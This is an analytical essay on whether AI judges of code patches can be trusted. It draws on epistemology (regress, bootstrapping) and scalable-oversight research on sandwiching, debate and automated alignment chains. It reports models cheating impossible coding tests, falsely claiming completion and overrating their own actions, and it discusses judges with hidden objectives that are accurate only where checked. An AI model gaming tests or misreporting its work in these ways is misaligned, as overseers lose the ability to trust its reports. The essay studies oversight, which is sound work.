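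High stakes do not always count against relying on an untested judge. Suppose L is 500G, but rejecting a patch would leave a security hole open, causing a loss of 50G. The threshold then falls to about 90%, and a developer at 94.95% should use the patch, because an expected loss of 24.3G is better than a certain loss of 50G. This supports Brown's view that action sometimes requires less than knowledge.

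The calculation requires only that the developer's evidence make it probable enough that her judge is reliable. She doesn't have to know that it is. Hawthorne and Stanley argue in *Knowledge and Action* that this is not enough, because a person should treat something as a reason for acting only if she knows it. In one of their examples, someone with a ticket in a 10,000-ticket lottery with a $5,000 prize sells it for a cent, reasoning that she will lose. They call her reasoning absurd because she doesn't know that she will lose, even though it is 99.99% likely. But we can explain why she shouldn't sell without mentioning knowledge, since the ticket is worth 50 cents on average. An engineer who reasons "the judge accepted it, so it works" makes a similar mistake when an unlikely error could do serious harm.

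### A correct rule that nobody can follow

An externalist may object that all this concerns how to make decisions, not which decisions are right. Perhaps the correct rule is "rely only on reliable judges". A developer who cannot tell whether her judge is reliable cannot use this rule as a guide, but a rule can state the right standard even if nobody can follow it deliberately. For example, "back the winning horse" is useless as advice, but it correctly identifies which bets pay.

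Hawthorne and Stanley defend their own rule in a similar way. Someone who acts on something she doesn't know has broken the rule, but she may have an excuse if she could not have been expected to realise that she didn't know it. They think complicating the rule to fit such cases would be a mistake. If the developer in Case C could not have noticed that the patches had become harder, externalists who excuse her belief can also excuse her use of those patches.

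It is harder to say what is wrong in Case A, where the company relied on a reliable judge and so complied with the externalist's rule. Hawthorne and Stanley describe a doctor who uses a needle without knowing that it is safe. He is very confident that it is, and he turns out to be right, but he still seems negligent. The externalist has to say that the doctor did the right thing but chose it in a bad way, since the same habit would sooner or later lead him to use an unsafe needle. The company's habit of installing whatever judge is available has the same fault.

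This answer is coherent, and an investigator who examined the company's records years later, after the failures had come to light, could use the externalist's rule to decide whether relying on the judge had been a mistake. The externalist can also point out that people misjudge their evidence, so a rule about evidence won't guide them perfectly either. But a developer can reread a test report or ask a colleague to check her reasoning, whereas she can't look up the true error rate on patches that nobody can assess. If she tried to follow the externalist's rule by guessing that she had the better of the two judges in the table, she could expect to lose 24.3G on every patch she used.

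## Can a judge's reliability be established without an endless chain of judges?

A developer who wants evidence about her judge needs some way to tell which of its verdicts are right. If she can't assess the patches herself, she could have a second judge check the first, but then she would need evidence about the second judge. This is the regress problem, which goes back to the sceptics of ancient Greece. Applied to AI judges, the argument has four premises:

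1. A developer may rely on a judge's verdicts only if she has first shown that the judge is reliable.
2. To show that a judge is reliable, she has to rely on some judge's verdicts.
3. The chain of judges must not return to a judge that is already in it.
4. The chain cannot go on for ever.

It follows that no developer may rely on any judge. The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks developers may rely on some judges must reject at least one premise.

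Reliabilists reject the demand to show reliability first. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, argues against a similar demand about perception. Suppose that seeing what looks like a tree cannot justify you in believing that a tree is there unless you are also justified in believing that such experiences are reliable. Why are the experience and the extra belief enough together, when the experience was not enough alone? If they need yet another belief about their own reliability, the demands never end. If they don't, something can justify a belief without a further check, and Alston asks why the experience could not have done so from the start. (Bergmann's dilemma for internalists relies on a similar regress.)

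This argument is strong against a demand that applies to every source of belief, but weaker against one that applies only to AI judges, because a developer who sees the word "accept" still has to infer that the patch works. The demand therefore still applies to judges, and an answer to the regress has to dispute one of the other premises.

### Endless chains, circles and stopping points

Infinitism is the theory that an endless series of reasons, none of them repeated, can justify a belief. Peter Klein, its best-known defender, requires only that a further reason always be available, not that anyone recite the whole series. Alston allowed that a person might have infinitely many beliefs, but thought it obvious that nobody could complete a demonstration with infinitely many steps. A stack of judges is more like a demonstration, since each judge has to exist and review the one below it. Alston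 also pointed out that people have only a limited variety of sources of belief, so a real chain would soon reuse one. Similarly, a handful of companies make the most capable AI models, so a tall stack of judges would soon include closely related models.

Coherentists accept circular justification, holding that beliefs can justify one another by fitting together into a consistent whole. On this view, a company might have three judges check one another and trust them all because the results agree. How much that agreement is worth depends on how the judges' errors are related, since three judges with the same blind spot would agree as well as three accurate ones. Coherentists can answer that the whole must also include what people observe, such as crashes, but then the company's trust no longer rests only on the judges' agreement.

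According to foundationalism, some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs, and the rest depend on them. Most companies treat judges this way. One model reviews every patch, a stronger model reviews a sample of the verdicts, and an engineer looks at a few of the hardest cases. The chain stops with the engineer. This works for easy patches, because she can tell whether they are good. If she can't assess the hard ones, her approval adds another unreliable layer, and stopping with her is arbitrary. McAleese and colleagues found that human raters miss errors even in work that people can assess.

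A better place to end the chain is a fact that nobody has to judge. An engineer who plants a fault in a patch knows it is there because she put it there, even if she could never have found it in someone else's code. If a patch crashes the product, people can see that without a model's verdict. Such facts provide evidence about a judge without coming from a judge, so the premise that only a judge's verdicts can show a judge to be reliable is false. It is a separate question how far this evidence extends to faults that nobody planted and that cause no crash.

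### Roxanne's fuel gauge

Some companies may be tempted to do without outside evidence of a judge's reliability. In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, whose car has a reliable fuel gauge. She doesn't know whether it is reliable and has never checked the tank in any other way, but she believes whatever the gauge shows. When it reads "F", she concludes that the tank is full, and then that the gauge was right that time. She does this on many days, with many different readings, and infers from the perfect record that the gauge is reliable.

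In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum goes through Roxanne's reasoning about her fuel gauge to show why it is a problem for reliabilists. Her eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in believing that the gauge reads "F". The gauge is reliable too, so she is justified in believing that the tank is full. From these beliefs she concludes that the gauge is reliable, using simple deduction and induction, which are also reliable. A simple form of reliabilism therefore implies that her conclusion is justified. Vogel called this procedure bootstrapping and thought that any theory that permits it must be wrong.

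Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem arises not only for reliabilism but for every theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable, including theories of default trust. He called it the problem of easy knowledge because such theories make it too easy to know that one's sources are reliable. The obvious remedy is a principle he labelled KR, which says that a source can give someone knowledge only if she knows that it is reliable.

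The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that KR as Cohen stated it is too weak to rule out Roxanne's reasoning, because it allows her to gain both pieces of knowledge at the same moment. James Van Cleve pointed out that a coherentist Roxanne could go through the same steps, and her beliefs about the tank and the gauge would become justified together at the end. To rule this out, KR must require her to know first that the gauge is reliable. But if people can find out that a source is reliable only by first knowing that some of its outputs are true, they can never gain either piece of knowledge. This is the ancient problem of the criterion, and it led Van Cleve to conclude that a theory must either allow easy knowledge or lead to scepticism.

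Companies that use AI judges don't have to make this choice for every source of belief. They can require prior evidence of a judge's reliability without requiring it for eyesight, and they can get that evidence by inspecting easy patches and planting faults in hard ones. If the judge's own verdicts are the only evidence about some class of patches, the companies will have no justification for believing those verdicts. This is a kind of scepticism, but it is limited to those patches and seems sensible there.

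### A judge that certifies its own verdicts

Suppose a judge has given 1,000 verdicts on hard patches, and the company asks it to mark each verdict right or wrong. If it always reaches the same verdict on the same patch, it will mark all 1,000 right, whether 950 of them were right or only 600. A developer who thought these two possibilities equally likely before seeing the perfect score should still think so afterwards.

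Roxanne's method gives the same result without the second round of marking. The developer reads "accept", believes that the patch works, and records that the judge was right. After 1,000 patches, her record shows no errors, although a judge with 95% accuracy will have made about 50. A reliabilist might argue from this that combining her beliefs is not a reliable way to reason, because each of the 1,000 is probably true but it is practically certain that they are not all true.

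That reply doesn't solve the problem, because Titelbaum gives a version in which one reading is enough. To adapt it to a judge, suppose the developer knows that her judge is either always right or, because someone swapped its labels, always wrong. It is in fact always right. It accepts a patch, so she believes that the patch works and then infers that the labels have not been swapped. She has combined only two beliefs, both from reliable sources, but she has plainly learned nothing about the labels.

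Models do not always give the same answer twice, so having a judge recheck its own work can be informative. If a judge is right 60% of the time and its errors are random, two runs will agree on only 52% of patches (0.6² + 0.4²). At 95% accuracy, they will agree on about 90%. Frequent disagreement would therefore reveal a poor judge. Goldman made a similar point about eyesight in 1999, arguing that if it were randomly unreliable, people would have many inconsistent beliefs. But an error with a systematic cause will recur on every run, so repetition will not reveal it.

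Evidence on whether current models can judge their own work is mixed. Transformer reports that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes failed to flag glaring problems in its work but identified them immediately when users asked about them. It also cites a study in which language models tended to rate their own actions as safer and more correct than they were. A company should therefore take seriously any fault that a judge finds in its own verdicts, but give little weight to its approval of them.

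### What is wrong with bootstrapping

Peter Markie and James Pryor have suggested that arguments like Roxanne's fail only as a way of persuading people. Someone who doubts the gauge will also doubt that the tank was full, so the argument gives her no reason to change her mind. Michael Bergmann adds that such an argument cannot remove a doubt that someone already has. For example, engineers who have read complaints about their judge cannot answer those complaints by citing its verdicts. Both points are correct, but neither explains Roxanne's mistake, since nobody in the story doubts the gauge.

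Another explanation for why Roxanne doesn't know the gauge is reliable is that she would have believed it was even if it hadn't been. Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick held that a person knows something only if she wouldn't believe it if it were false. But this condition also rules out ordinary knowledge. If you leave ice cubes in the sun on a hot afternoon, you know by evening that they have melted, although you would still believe this if by some fluke they hadn't.

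Titelbaum's own diagnosis is that Roxanne conducts a "no-lose investigation". An investigation of some claim is of this kind if three things are true of the investigator when she begins:

- She is not yet justified in believing the claim.
- She knows that the investigation will not justify her in believing that the claim is false.
- She knows that if the claim is true, the investigation will justify her in believing it.

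His example is a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders him to spend the evening telling stories of his conquests, which must be true if he is a ladies' man and convincingly invented if he isn't. All the stories turn out to be true, but by the end of the evening the king has no better reason than before to believe that the jester is a ladies' man.

The definition depends on what the investigator knows in advance. If you drill for oil where there is oil, the drilling is bound to support the claim that there is some, but you didn't know that when you started. In the same way, planting faults is a fair test of a judge even if the judge will find them all, but asking it to repeat its 1,000 verdicts is not, because the developer already knows the result.

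Jonathan Weisberg blames what he calls epistemic feedback. Roxanne starts with the gauge readings and infers how full the tank was each day. Those conclusions then make it more probable that the gauge is reliable than the readings alone did, even though all their information came from the readings. Weisberg would ban all such reasoning, but Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue that a complete ban is unwarranted and that fairly modest restrictions are enough to block Roxanne's reasoning.

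Titelbaum's test is the easiest for a company to apply, because the company can ask before any check which results would count against the judge. Even checking the share of patches a judge accepts can satisfy this test, because the accurate judge in Cases A and B accepts 80% of the company's patches and the poor one in Case C only about 57%. (Titelbaum rules out such clues for Roxanne by having her brother drive the car or add fuel each day before she looks.) The check is weak, since a judge that accepted 80% of patches at random would also pass, but the company can't know in advance that its judge will pass.

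Reliabilists cannot simply add a ban on no-lose investigations. If a reliable verdict justifies the developer in believing that a patch works, and she can see that the judge accepted the patch, then she seems justified in inferring that the judge was right about it. To block the inference, a reliabilist must deny either that the verdict justified her belief or that she is justified in believing what her justified beliefs entail. Internalists can block it more easily. On their view, until the developer has evidence about the judge, its verdict gives her no reason to become more confident in the patch, so she cannot use the verdict to infer that the judge was right.

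### The same circle in perception

Alston begins his defence of circular arguments by pointing out that we cannot do without them. Suppose you see a goldfinch and I want to check that you were right. I can look for myself, check a photograph, or have a machine read the photograph, but at some point somebody has to look at something. Any argument that perception is reliable uses premises that come from perception. Alston called this epistemic circularity, and he called a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability is circular in this way. Memory, introspection and reasoning seem to be basic sources too.

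He argued that this kind of circularity need not prevent an argument from justifying its conclusion. The claim that perception is reliable is not one of the premises. A person takes it for granted in practice when she trusts her eyes, but she need not already be justified in believing it. If experience alone can justify her belief that there is a goldfinch outside, she can collect many such beliefs and infer from them that perception is reliable.

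According to Alston, nobody can give a complete defence of a belief, in which every premise is also defended. To defend a belief about the goldfinch, you would have to defend the principle that experience justifies such beliefs, and then the claim that perception is reliable, which is where you started. He compared defending a belief to tying it down with a rope, since you can tie down any belief as securely as you like but cannot also tie down every rope.

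The same defence would work equally well for an untested judge and for almost any other source. If people can trust their eyes although every argument for doing so is circular, perhaps they can also trust a judge on questions that only judges can answer. But Alston himself wrote in 1993 that if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, a gazer can use its record to show that it is. He admitted that such an argument does not help us tell good sources from bad ones, which is what we want to do when we ask whether a source is reliable. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that accepting circular arguments has more serious drawbacks than Alston thought.

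In 1993 he therefore gave a practical reason for relying on perception: people can't live without it and have no better-supported practice to replace it with. He later gave up this argument. The reason doesn't apply to a company relying on a judge, because the company can leave a patch out of its product. It can also use perception to test the judge on at least some patches, and on those the judge is not a basic source.

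### When each AI generation helps to certify the next

The regress arises in practice in plans to automate alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper that Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published in May 2026, describes such a plan as a chain. A system called Agent N works with human researchers to estimate the probability that its successor, Agent N+1, is not scheming. Scheming means strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. The hope is that if each step in capability is small, every agent will be able to do the research its successor requires.

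The chain starts with Agent 0, which the plan requires not to be scheming. No agent certifies itself, so the plan also differs from Roxanne's procedure. But an agent can have no hidden objectives and still be bad at research. Bowkis and colleagues therefore add that if Agent N+1 will do alignment research, the assessment must also estimate whether people can evaluate its work well enough to assess Agent N+2.

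They think the plan could fail even if none of the agents is scheming. Much alignment research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria of success and which people tend to misjudge in systematic ways. Deciding whether a picture contains a bus is fuzzy but easy to supervise, whereas deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about another is much harder. Developers cannot safely test a powerful system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and judge how relevant it is.

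Combining the evidence is also difficult. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers by Agent N that each suggest Agent N+1 is not scheming, but all depend on the same assumption about how AI systems behave. As an illustration, suppose each paper's result is three times as likely if Agent N+1 is not scheming as if it is. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers would raise the probability that it is not scheming to 99.998%. If the ten papers amount to one piece of evidence, the probability is only 75%. Treating them as independent can therefore make the combined assessment far too confident, even if no individual paper is wrong.

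The paper gives several reasons why errors by AI agents may be harder to find than errors in human research. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be those that people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Current models already misreport their work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when Anthropic gave it impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues say that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but they expect this to change as the tasks get harder.

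Other sciences often recover from shared mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give up the idea. In alignment, researchers may discover a shared mistake only by deploying a dangerous system.

A long chain also requires each step to be very reliable. If ten handovers each have an independent 95% chance of being sound, all ten will be sound only about 60% of the time, as with the ten subtasks in the decomposition example. For the whole chain to have a 95% chance of being sound, each handover would need a chance of about 99.5%. If each handover stayed at 95% but people found and repaired half of the unsound ones in time, the whole chain's chance would rise from 60% to about 78%.

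These figures are illustrative, and a real developer would not know the right ones. If assessors could not detect an unsound handover, she would see ten favourable assessments whether or not the chain was sound. Her position would then be much like Roxanne's with her perfect record, except that a visible disaster along the way would give the developer evidence that Roxanne could never get.

### The case for going ahead

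Some supporters of automation think there may be no good alternative. According to Transformer, Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, has argued that automating alignment research will be crucial to preventing ever-smarter AI systems from wreaking havoc. The worry is that AI will soon develop too fast for human safety researchers to keep up. This argument is compatible with every premise of the regress. Like Alston's practical defence of perception, it gives people a reason to use a method without showing that it is reliable. Even if Carlsmith is right that they should try it, they would still need evidence before believing a favourable assessment.

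Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is more optimistic that the plan will work. He says that models across the industry are becoming more aligned with each iteration. He also argues that researchers need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He considers this much easier than aligning superhuman systems directly. On this view, people can check the first automated researcher because it is roughly at their level. Leike thus rejects the premise that only another judge can show a judge to be reliable, and ends the chain with human assessment.

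Bowkis and colleagues reject that stopping point for fuzzy tasks, because people misjudge such tasks even when the work is no more sophisticated than their own. It is also unclear how researchers' own assessments could lead them to trust a model more than themselves. When they and the model disagreed, they would need another way to find out who was right. Leike conceded in January 2026 that alignment was still "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. Seth Herd of the Astera Institute adds that a chatbot's good behaviour is very little evidence about more capable systems that work much more independently.

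Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the research organisation Transluce, also denies that only a judge can certify a judge, but he appeals to checkable facts rather than human assessment. He argues that many oversight tasks have answers that are hard to find but easy to verify. Finding a request that makes a coding assistant insert malware may take a long search, for example, but any competent person can confirm that the request works. Developers can therefore train specialised overseers on large amounts of checkable data. Transluce trained a small model to describe what activates individual parts of a neural network, and scored its descriptions by how well they predicted the activity. The model outperformed GPT-4, which was probably about ten times larger. If overseers can be smaller than the systems they oversee, developers do not need a chain of ever more powerful judges.

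This is the most promising of the three replies, because it replaces a judge's opinion with something people can check. But certifying a new agent means establishing that it has no serious hidden fault, and a search that finds nothing is much harder to verify than one that finds malware. Steinhardt hopes that questions nobody can verify directly will break down into simpler ones that people can. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people can judge every subtask, and they also object that no existing protocol can properly combine answers whose errors are related.

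## What tests on checkable questions show about uncheckable ones

A developer can use planted faults or crashes to test a judge without relying on another judge. But she mostly wants the judge for patches that she can't check this way. She can use statistics to estimate how well the judge does on patches like the ones in her test. To apply that estimate to the other patches, she needs some reason to think that they don't differ in a way that affects the judge's accuracy.

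### What a perfect score supports

To validate a judge, a developer collects cases whose right answers she knows, gets the judge's verdicts without showing it those answers, and counts the errors. If the judge's true error rate is p and its errors are independent, the chance of a perfect score on n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this value of p the 95% upper bound on the error rate. The bound is about 1% after a perfect score on 300 cases and about 0.1% after one on 3,000. A single error in 300 cases raises the bound from about 1% to about 1.6%.

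The bound means that a judge with an error rate above 1% would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the judge's error rate is below 1%. The difference matters if a company tries many judges and keeps the best. If 20 judges each err in 1% of cases, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets a perfect score on 300 cases.

False acceptances need a separate bound. One in six of the company's patches is bad, so a random sample of 300 will contain about 50 bad ones. If the judge rejects all 50, the upper bound on its rate of false acceptance is about 6%. To lower that bound to 1%, the company would have to check about 1,800 patches to find the 300 bad ones it would need.

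Reliability is harder to prove when errors do great harm. If using a bad patch loses 1,000 times what a good one gains, about 99.9% of accepted patches must be good. To show this, engineers would have to check about 3,000 accepted patches and find nothing wrong in any of them. A judge that only just met the standard would pass this test about one time in 20, so the company would need a considerably better judge to have much chance of passing.

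These figures also assume that the cases are independent and typical. Three hundred patches with the same fault planted in different files are closer to one test than to 300. A random sample supports a conclusion only about patches like those in it. The company in Case C overlooked this when it moved from easy patches to hard ones.

### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

A developer who uses the judge on patches that nobody can check has to infer that, because it is rarely wrong on patches that can be checked, it is also rarely wrong on these. Some plans for scalable oversight depend on the same kind of inference. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a plan in which people judge debates between AI systems. Researchers would train these people on many subjects where the answers are known, then have them judge debates on a much harder and more alien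 subject. The speaker calls it a "big open question" whether this would work.

The rival hypothesis is that the judge is right only where someone can check it. Both hypotheses predict a perfect score on the test, so a perfect score does not favour either one. But it can still raise the developer's confidence in the judge's verdicts on uncheckable patches. Suppose that before the test she puts the chance that the judge is reliable on all patches at 30%, the chance that it is reliable only on checkable ones at 10%, and the chance that it is poor on both at 60%. A perfect score on 300 patches practically rules out the last possibility, which raises the first to 75% and the second to 25%. Another 3,000 perfect results would not change these figures.

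How seriously to take the rival hypothesis, that the judge is reliable only on checkable questions, depends on whether anything could connect a question's being checkable with the judge's being right about it. A pocket calculator is almost certainly right about multiplications nobody has ever done by hand, because it follows the same steps whatever the numbers are. A fridge light is on every time anyone looks, but that doesn't show it is always on, because opening the door switches it on. With AI judges, we have to consider several ways that accuracy could depend on whether a question is checkable.

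The most obvious difference between checkable and uncheckable questions is difficulty. Patches that people can't check are often complicated, which may make them hard for the judge too. A developer can test this by sorting her checkable patches by how long an engineer needs to check them. If the judge is right on 97% of the patches that take ten minutes and 80% of those that take a week, she should expect it to do even worse on patches her engineers can't check at all. If its accuracy stays level, difficulty is less likely to be a problem. She can also keep old verdicts on patches that nobody could check at the time and see which of those patches later fail.

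A second possibility is that the judge learned from people's labels. Training could correct its mistakes where people could tell right answers from wrong ones, but where they couldn't, it may have learned to give answers that merely look right. A third is that the judge has a hidden objective and is accurate exactly where it could be caught. Sorting patches by difficulty doesn't test either of these. To test the second, the developer needs questions that the people who trained the judge could not check but somebody else can.

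### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a kind of experiment that supplies such questions. Researchers choose a task on which a model is "sandwiched" between most people, who are worse at it, and experts, who are better. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help. The experts mark the results only after the non-experts think they have succeeded. The non-experts are in the position of a developer who can't check her judge, but here the experts can find out whether that confidence was justified. Researchers hope to find methods dependable enough to use later where no experts can mark the answers.

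Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version that used published answers in place of the experts. People answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that often made mistakes. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story.

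| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model scored about ten percentage points higher than the model alone, and 18 to 28 points higher than people alone. They were much worse at judging when to be confident than at answering the questions. Bowman and colleagues combined the participants' answers in a vote weighted by confidence. The vote reached its maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the MMLU questions, but was right on only 81% of those.

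The experiment was also small, and its conditions were fairly forgiving. Only four people's results counted for each task, because Bowman and colleagues left out one participant in each group who did better alone than the model did. The exclusion was reasonable, since the design requires non-experts, but it makes it harder to see when a model's help is no use. They also showed participants the correct answer after every question, which developers can't get for questions nobody can check. This feedback may not have helped much, as participants' accuracy with the model improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of their work.

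### Debate with the answers hidden

Participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment sometimes accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible. Debate is meant to expose such claims. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on QuALITY. Two copies of a model read a story, and one argued for the right answer to a question about it while the other argued for a wrong one. The judge could not read the story, but the debaters could quote from it, and software marked for the judge which quotations were genuine.

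Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. Model judges were right 76% of the time with help and 48% without it. Khan and colleagues also tested "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can question the model. Human judges were then right 78% of the time, and model judges 54%.

Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince a judge. Surprisingly, this made judges more accurate in debates, because it helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent, though it made judges less accurate in consultancy. A developer could select arguments the same way on questions nobody can answer, since this requires no ground truth, but Khan and colleagues needed ground truth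 to find out that it helped in debates.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to more kinds of task. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random. Debate also beat having the judge answer alone on reading tasks where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results of that comparison were mixed on tasks where the debaters and the judge had the same information.

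These are good results for debate, but the comparison with consultancy overstates its advantage. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is already in something like a consultancy. In the experiments, however, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would be right half the time. Ordinary models choose their own answers and are usually right, so always agreeing with them is a much better policy and much harder for any method of oversight to beat.

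### Checking an answer one has already seen

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people in this more realistic position. They first reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' data and found that, on the MMLU questions, participants were less likely to be right if they had more than one exchange with the model. This suggests that some of the original gain came from a simple strategy of answering when you know the answer and accepting the model's when you don't. But people may have talked longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern. The strategy also works only while people know things the model doesn't, and it does not explain the gain on QuALITY.

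Their first experiment used questions that participants were unlikely to know anything about. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They then discussed each question with a model and could change their answer. The model's own answer was right on three of the four questions, and participants had been told only that it was right most of the time. The participants' final answers were right 71% of the time. If they had always accepted the model's answer, they would have been right 75% of the time.

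Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, as in a short debate. This made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but they did better than the others on the questions the model had got wrong. This is some evidence for debate, because oversight has to work on such questions, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance.

The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to find the model's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, participants gave a first opinion, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. GPT-4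 was again right 75% of the time, so both groups would have done slightly better by accepting its answers without any research.

The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became surer of the conclusion whenever they confirmed any of the claims that led up to it. A wrong answer about surgery may contain a dozen true statements, each of which gives someone who looks it up another reason to believe the answer. A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers and was right 73% of the time on average. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, did better than all 106 people in the main experiment. The group is too small to show that people research better without seeing a model's answer, but its results do show that correct answers could be found through research.

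Both experiments used models from 2023. A better model would be wrong less often, but its mistakes would probably be harder to spot, so there is little reason to think people have become better at finding them.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, show that people are better at telling an accurate AI adviser from an inaccurate one when they learn the right answers. Participants discussed five reasoning questions in turn with an adviser that always argued for the right answer or one that always argued for the wrong answer. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to follow the accurate adviser 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the accurate adviser 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48% of the time, and Jones and colleagues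 conclude that a record of being helpful made no difference.

Someone who worked with an adviser for a year might notice more than someone who had only five conversations with it. But people did about as well on these questions as they would have by guessing, and an adviser that is always wrong should be about the easiest kind to detect. So if an engineer says she has developed a feel for when to trust her judge on uncheckable patches, we should ask how she found out which verdicts were right.

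### What hidden answers can stand in for

Sandwiching can test one version of the rival hypothesis, that a judge is right only where the people training or using it could check. If non-experts train a judge of medical answers and doctors later find it accurate on questions the non-experts could not assess, that version is false for that judge on those questions. Experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation test a similar version by hiding the right answers from a model's teacher. Sandwiching is also good at finding failures. Without an answer key, nobody would have known that doing research was making the freelancers more confident in wrong answers.

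Experiments on checkable questions can't test whether a judge is right only where somebody can check its verdicts, because somebody knows the answers in every such experiment. Needing known answers also limits which questions researchers can use. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with enough time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous. Developers want scalable oversight for many tasks that lack such clear answers. Nobody has an answer key for the fuzzy research tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe, so nobody can measure how well a method carries over to them.

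Hiding a text from the judge is also an imperfect substitute for a real difference in ability. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their judges lacked only information, whereas future models may reason better than the people supervising them. They add that their results depend on the verified quotations, without which a debater with the wrong answer could have made up a different story in which its answer was right. The quotations let the judges check a good deal of the evidence for an answer they could not check directly. A developer can similarly check the evidence for a verdict if her judge gives its reasons as tests she can run, but not if it offers only its opinion of a patch.

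Suitable questions are also getting harder to find, because experts' answers are useful as a key only when the model is worse than the experts. The talk describes GPQA, a set of science questions written by people with PhD-level training, of which GPT-4 answered only 39% correctly even when it could search the web. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) reports that GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, got about 60%.

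### Estimating accuracy when each expert knows only part of the answer

Yin and colleagues propose a way to measure accuracy on questions that no single expert can answer. For example, a heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure that it isn't heart disease. If the question is multiple-choice, she can rule out one wrong option.

Suppose that each question has K options, and that experts have ruled out one wrong option on each, drawn evenly from the K − 1 wrong ones. Let A be the AI's accuracy and q the share of questions on which it picks the excluded option. When the AI is right, it never picks the excluded option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that this is the excluded one is 1/(K − 1). So q = (1 − A)/(K − 1), which gives

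A = 1 − (K − 1)q.

With four options, an AI that picks the excluded one 5% of the time is right 85% of the time. (Yin and colleagues write the formula in terms of how often the AI avoids the excluded option, which comes to the same thing.)

The formula is reliable only if every wrong option is equally likely to be excluded. A judge that is right on 60% of four-option questions should then pick the excluded option 13.3% of the time. But if experts rule out whichever option is most obviously wrong, the judge will seldom have picked it. If it does so 5% of the time, the formula will give an accuracy of 85% instead of 60%. Yin and colleagues avoid this by choosing one of the K specialists at random for each question and asking only whether the answer lies in her field. If she says no, she has excluded a randomly chosen option. If she says yes, the right answer is known, and the question goes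 into a separate set that can be combined with the first.

Mistakes by the specialists push the estimate the other way. If 1% of the excluded options are actually right, an AI that is 85% accurate will appear to be about 83% accurate.

The method also needs more data, since each exclusion gives less information than a full answer. At 85% accuracy with four options, an equally precise estimate takes about 3.4 times as many exclusions as right answers. Yin and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers, from which they generated the exclusions. With enough exclusions to match the precision of 300 ordinary answers, they estimated GPT-5-nano's accuracy on a harder version of MMLU at 75.7%, close to the 78.0% they got using all the right answers. With 16 options and only a few hundred questions, the estimates were too erratic to be much use. No specialists took part, so the tests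 confirm the mathematics but don't show that specialists would answer as the method requires.

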